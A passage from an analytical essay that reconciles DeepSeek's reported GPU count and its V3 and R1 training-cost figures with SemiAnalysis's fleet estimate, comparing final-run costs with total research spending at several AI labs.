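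Liang's remarks conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate mainly over the number of H800s and H100s. SemiAnalysis's estimate of those chips alone comes to 20,000 H100-equivalents, at least twice what Liang's remarks allow, so the remarks rule out its mix of chips. They do not strictly rule out a total of about 50,000 Hoppers, because an H20 adds so little computing power. A fleet of 2,200 H800s and 48,000 H20s would have the computing power of only 9,400 H100s. But a fleet made up almost entirely of H20s is hard to reconcile with a public service that ran only on H800s.

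Uncertainty about what Liang meant by "H" is one defence of SemiAnalysis's estimate, but a weak one. The H100, the H800 and the later H200 all have the same rated computing power, so it makes no difference which of them he meant. If he meant the H20, his whole stock would have equalled about 3,000 H100s, and the part in place before the spring would have equalled under 1,500, less than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. He might have been comparing chips by memory speed instead of computing power, but by that measure an H20 is worth slightly more than an H100, and SemiAnalysis's fleet would equal over 50,000 H100s.

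Undelivered orders could explain part of the gap. The US government began requiring export licences for the H20 in April 2025, so Nvidia may never have delivered many of the H20s that DeepSeek had reportedly ordered. But removing all 30,000 H20s lowers SemiAnalysis's total by only 4,500, to 20,000, which is still at least twice Liang's figure of 10,000 at most.

A more serious complication is that SemiAnalysis counted GPUs that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, while Liang was telling investors about DeepSeek. He may have left out the hedge fund's chips, particularly if the two businesses had divided their hardware before outsiders bought shares in DeepSeek. However, this would explain the gap only if High-Flyer had kept at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than DeepSeek had, and Liang told Yu in 2023 that trading needed only a few cards. A count of DeepSeek's own machines would also leave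 out rented chips. But Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself, and Patel and colleagues wrote that it mostly ran its own data centres, so rental was probably a small part of its computing power in January 2025.

Liang also had reasons to make the fleet sound small. He was explaining why DeepSeek needed to spend billions on chips, and the company's reputation rests on achieving a lot with few resources. He told the investors that DeepSeek had started without much money or many cards, though High-Flyer already had about 10,000 A100s when it founded the company. He clearly counts a large fleet as "not many", so his description of the 2025 stock as "fairly small" should carry less weight than the number.

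The number is harder to dismiss because Liang was speaking to people who were investing in the company and could ask to see its assets, and the host asked them not to pass on figures such as the card count. He also does not seem to have been hiding banned chips. Comparing DeepSeek with China's large internet companies, he reportedly said that it could buy some "non-compliant" cards. He did not name the chips or say when DeepSeek had bought any, so the remark does not confirm the 10,000 H100s. But if he was willing to tell investors that much, he had little reason to leave thousands of H100s out of the total.

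## How one training run relates to total cost

DeepSeek could have trained V3 with less than $6 million of computing time whether it had 5,000 Hopper GPUs or 50,000, because the cost of a run depends on the GPU-hours it uses. The cost of the whole fleet depends on how many machines the owner buys and how long they last. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure, and much of the dispute in early 2025 came from treating the two as competing estimates of what the same model cost.

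### One item on the bill

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure "wrong". They compare it to giving the price of one item on a product's bill of materials (the list of everything that goes into it) as the price of the whole product.

Patel and colleagues' main example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek invented. When a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's method compresses these stored results by about 93%, which makes the model much cheaper to serve. They write that the method took several months to develop and used a whole team's working hours as well as GPU time. They also list the costs of ablations, collecting and cleaning data, and salaries.

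Salaries alone could be many times the cost of the run. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 staff and report that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If everyone earned that much, which is very unlikely, the payroll would be $195 million a year. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and thought they could easily cost over $10 million a year.

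These costs are real, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had said that its figure excluded earlier research and ablations. Lambert's post first said that the cited numbers were "not yet true". After a reader pointed out the disclaimer, he added a note saying he mostly meant the public's reaction to the release. The error was mainly in how other people repeated the figure.

Patel and colleagues also list the hardware's total cost of ownership among the missing items. That is only partly right, because rent of $2 an hour already covers two months' use of the machines.

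Nobody can give a single total cost for V3, because it shares methods with other DeepSeek models. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in V2, in May 2024, and used it again in V3 and R1. An accountant could charge the whole cost of developing it to V2 or divide that cost among all the models that use it. Even someone with access to DeepSeek's books would have to choose a rule, and V3's total would depend on that choice.

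### Charging V3 for its share of the fleet

The $1.6 billion is the price of machines that High-Flyer and DeepSeek would use for several years to train many models, serve users, run experiments and trade, so it is not the "true cost of V3" either. A fairer method is to count only the cost of the machines used for V3, for as long as they were used for it.

SemiAnalysis's figures imply that owning and running all 60,000 chips costs $636 million a year. V3's pre-training took 2,048 of them for 54 days, so its share is

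$636 million × (2,048 ÷ 60,000) × (54 ÷ 365) ≈ $3.2 million.

DeepSeek priced those 54 days at $5.3 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the fleet therefore implies a cheaper run than DeepSeek reported.

The $3.2 million is somewhat too low because it uses an average over the whole pool, which includes cheaper chips such as the old A100s. If an H800 and its share of a server cost $30,000, and running costs rise in proportion to the purchase price, the run's share comes to about $3.6 million. The calculation also assumes that every GPU is always in use. If the fleet stood idle a third of the time, spreading the cost of the idle hours over the working ones would raise the charge to about $5.4 million. The idle share is only an assumption, so the close match with DeepSeek's price shows that the two sides' figures are compatible but doesn't confirm either.

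The size of the fleet hardly affects this result. A fleet half as large, with the same mix of chips, would cost about half as much, but V3 would use twice the share of it, so the charge would still be about $3.2 million. The final-run figure and the fleet estimate can therefore both be true, and the low cost of the run is not evidence for or against the estimate of 50,000 Hoppers.

### Final runs at other laboratories

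A fair comparison is between one final training run and another. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens. V3 took 2.788 million on almost the same amount of text, so Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours.

Most of that gap comes from the design of the models. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, also a ratio of about 11. DeepSeek's engineers got about as much computation out of each GPU-hour as Meta's did, on chips with slower links, but training their model took far less computation.

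Both models date from 2024, and the comparison is now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which followed in early 2025, had a much larger training run. The research group Epoch AI gives 40,000 H100s and 90 days as the low ends of its ranges for that run, which works out to 86 million GPU-hours, 31 times V3's total.

### Research spending at other laboratories

OpenAI's spending gives an idea of how much computing goes into research before a final run. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, not counting $1.8 billion for serving users. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion that press reports described as training and $2 billion for research. The research figure is less certain because the reports gave $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI reached $2 billion by assuming two years. The underlying documents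 also dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last months of the year.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended this work to two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs for each company's released models and divided it by the company's research spending to get the share spent on final runs. The last column below multiplies that share by research spending.

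| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480M |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27M |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32M |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run spending is a rough guess for a single video model. Z.ai's research total leaves out hardware the company owns. But final runs are clearly a minority of the spending at all three companies.

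If the final run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research computing behind V3, that computing cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. Drawing on experience, Lambert estimated that the pre-training experiments for V3 probably took two to four times the computing of the reported run, or $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's rate. Laboratories usually test ideas in thousands of small runs, and Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to decide how to post-train one.

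V3's full computing bill was probably several times the famous figure, but less than a tenth of what SemiAnalysis's fleet would cost in a year. At $2 an hour, $58 million would rent about 3,300 H800s for a year. The rest of a 60,000-chip fleet would need other uses, such as serving users, training other models or trading.

### A year of DeepSeek's spending

Lambert also estimated DeepSeek's total costs for a year, and put them closer to $500 million than to the $5.5 million in circulation. That is not far from the $636 million implied by SemiAnalysis, although Lambert's figure includes staff and SemiAnalysis's does not. The two estimates are not independent, because Lambert assumed a fleet of 20,000 to 50,000 chips and took the upper number from Patel. He also described the chips as "A100 equivalent", whereas Patel had written about Hoppers. If the fleet was much smaller, both yearly totals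 are too high.

The Information (2026) reported that DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026 and still made a net loss, so its costs averaged at least $10 million a month. This is weak evidence of its costs in 2024, when it was smaller. Company accounts also spread the price of hardware over several years, so DeepSeek may have spent far more cash on new machines than it counted as hardware costs in those months.

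OpenAI's spending has grown much faster than readers would expect from these comparisons. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What R1 cost

The confusion between one run and the total returned in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1, its reasoning model. DeepSeek made R1 by taking the base version of V3 and training it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the method in *Nature* and put the cost in a supplement. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same breakdown:

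| Stage | Time on 512 H800s | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some reports give 648 GPUs instead of 512. The paper gives the number as "64*8", meaning 64 servers of eight GPUs, and those reports probably dropped the multiplication sign. The hours confirm 512, because 512 GPUs running for 198 hours make 101,000 GPU-hours, while 648 would make 128,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News has the right number of GPUs but says R1 trained for 80 hours in total, and those hours account for only $82,000 of the cost.

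The $294,000 for R1 comes on top of the cost of training V3, its base model. The main text of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains this, but the line under its headline says that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000. With V3 included, the computing for R1's final runs cost about $5.9 million, and the $294,000 paid for the last 5% of it. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* also mentions the base model, but it compares the $294,000 with Dario Amodei's projection that building a much larger future model could cost more than $100 billion.

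### Did DeepSeek hide R1's computing?

The disclosure also tests SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek left the amount of computing used for R1 out of its January 2025 paper to hide a larger GPU fleet. Patel and colleagues expected reinforcement learning, especially creating synthetic training examples, to need a lot of computing.

According to DeepSeek's figures, R1 was trained on a quarter as many GPUs as V3, for less than two weeks, and creating the training examples took 3% of the GPU hours. Publishing those numbers in January would have revealed nothing about a larger fleet, so their omission no longer supports SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper GPUs, though the estimate could still be right.

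DeepSeek released the figures nearly eight months after SemiAnalysis made its accusation, and no outsider has audited them. Epoch AI's estimate from early 2025 gives them some independent support. Using only published details, Epoch AI put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, which is more than three times DeepSeek's later figure but still small compared with the cost of V3.

Epoch AI was most uncertain about how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. *DeepSeek-R1* gives only 512 for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way, with a fresh round of answers every 16 steps. If R1-Zero used those settings, its roughly 8,000 steps took 500 rounds, and the reported 198 hours allows 24 minutes for each. The longest answer those settings allow, 32,768 tokens, would take 11 minutes at the 50 tokens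 a second that Epoch AI cites for R1, so the reported time is long enough.

The 5,000 GPU-hours for creating examples also look feasible. DeepSeek kept about 800,000 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, so each GPU had to produce about 240 usable tokens a second. That is about the output of five requests at 50 tokens a second. A GPU can work on many requests at once, which leaves room for the attempts DeepSeek threw away.

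The complete research behind R1 very likely used far more computing than the final runs, as SemiAnalysis could still argue. A table of only the final runs would not have shown this in January, just as it did not in September. The table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek mentions running on A100s. (Reuters called this DeepSeek's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, but An and colleagues had described the 10,000-chip cluster in 2024.) The table also omits the 32-billion-parameter version, the ablations, the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and the wages of the researchers and the people who checked the model's written reasoning by hand.
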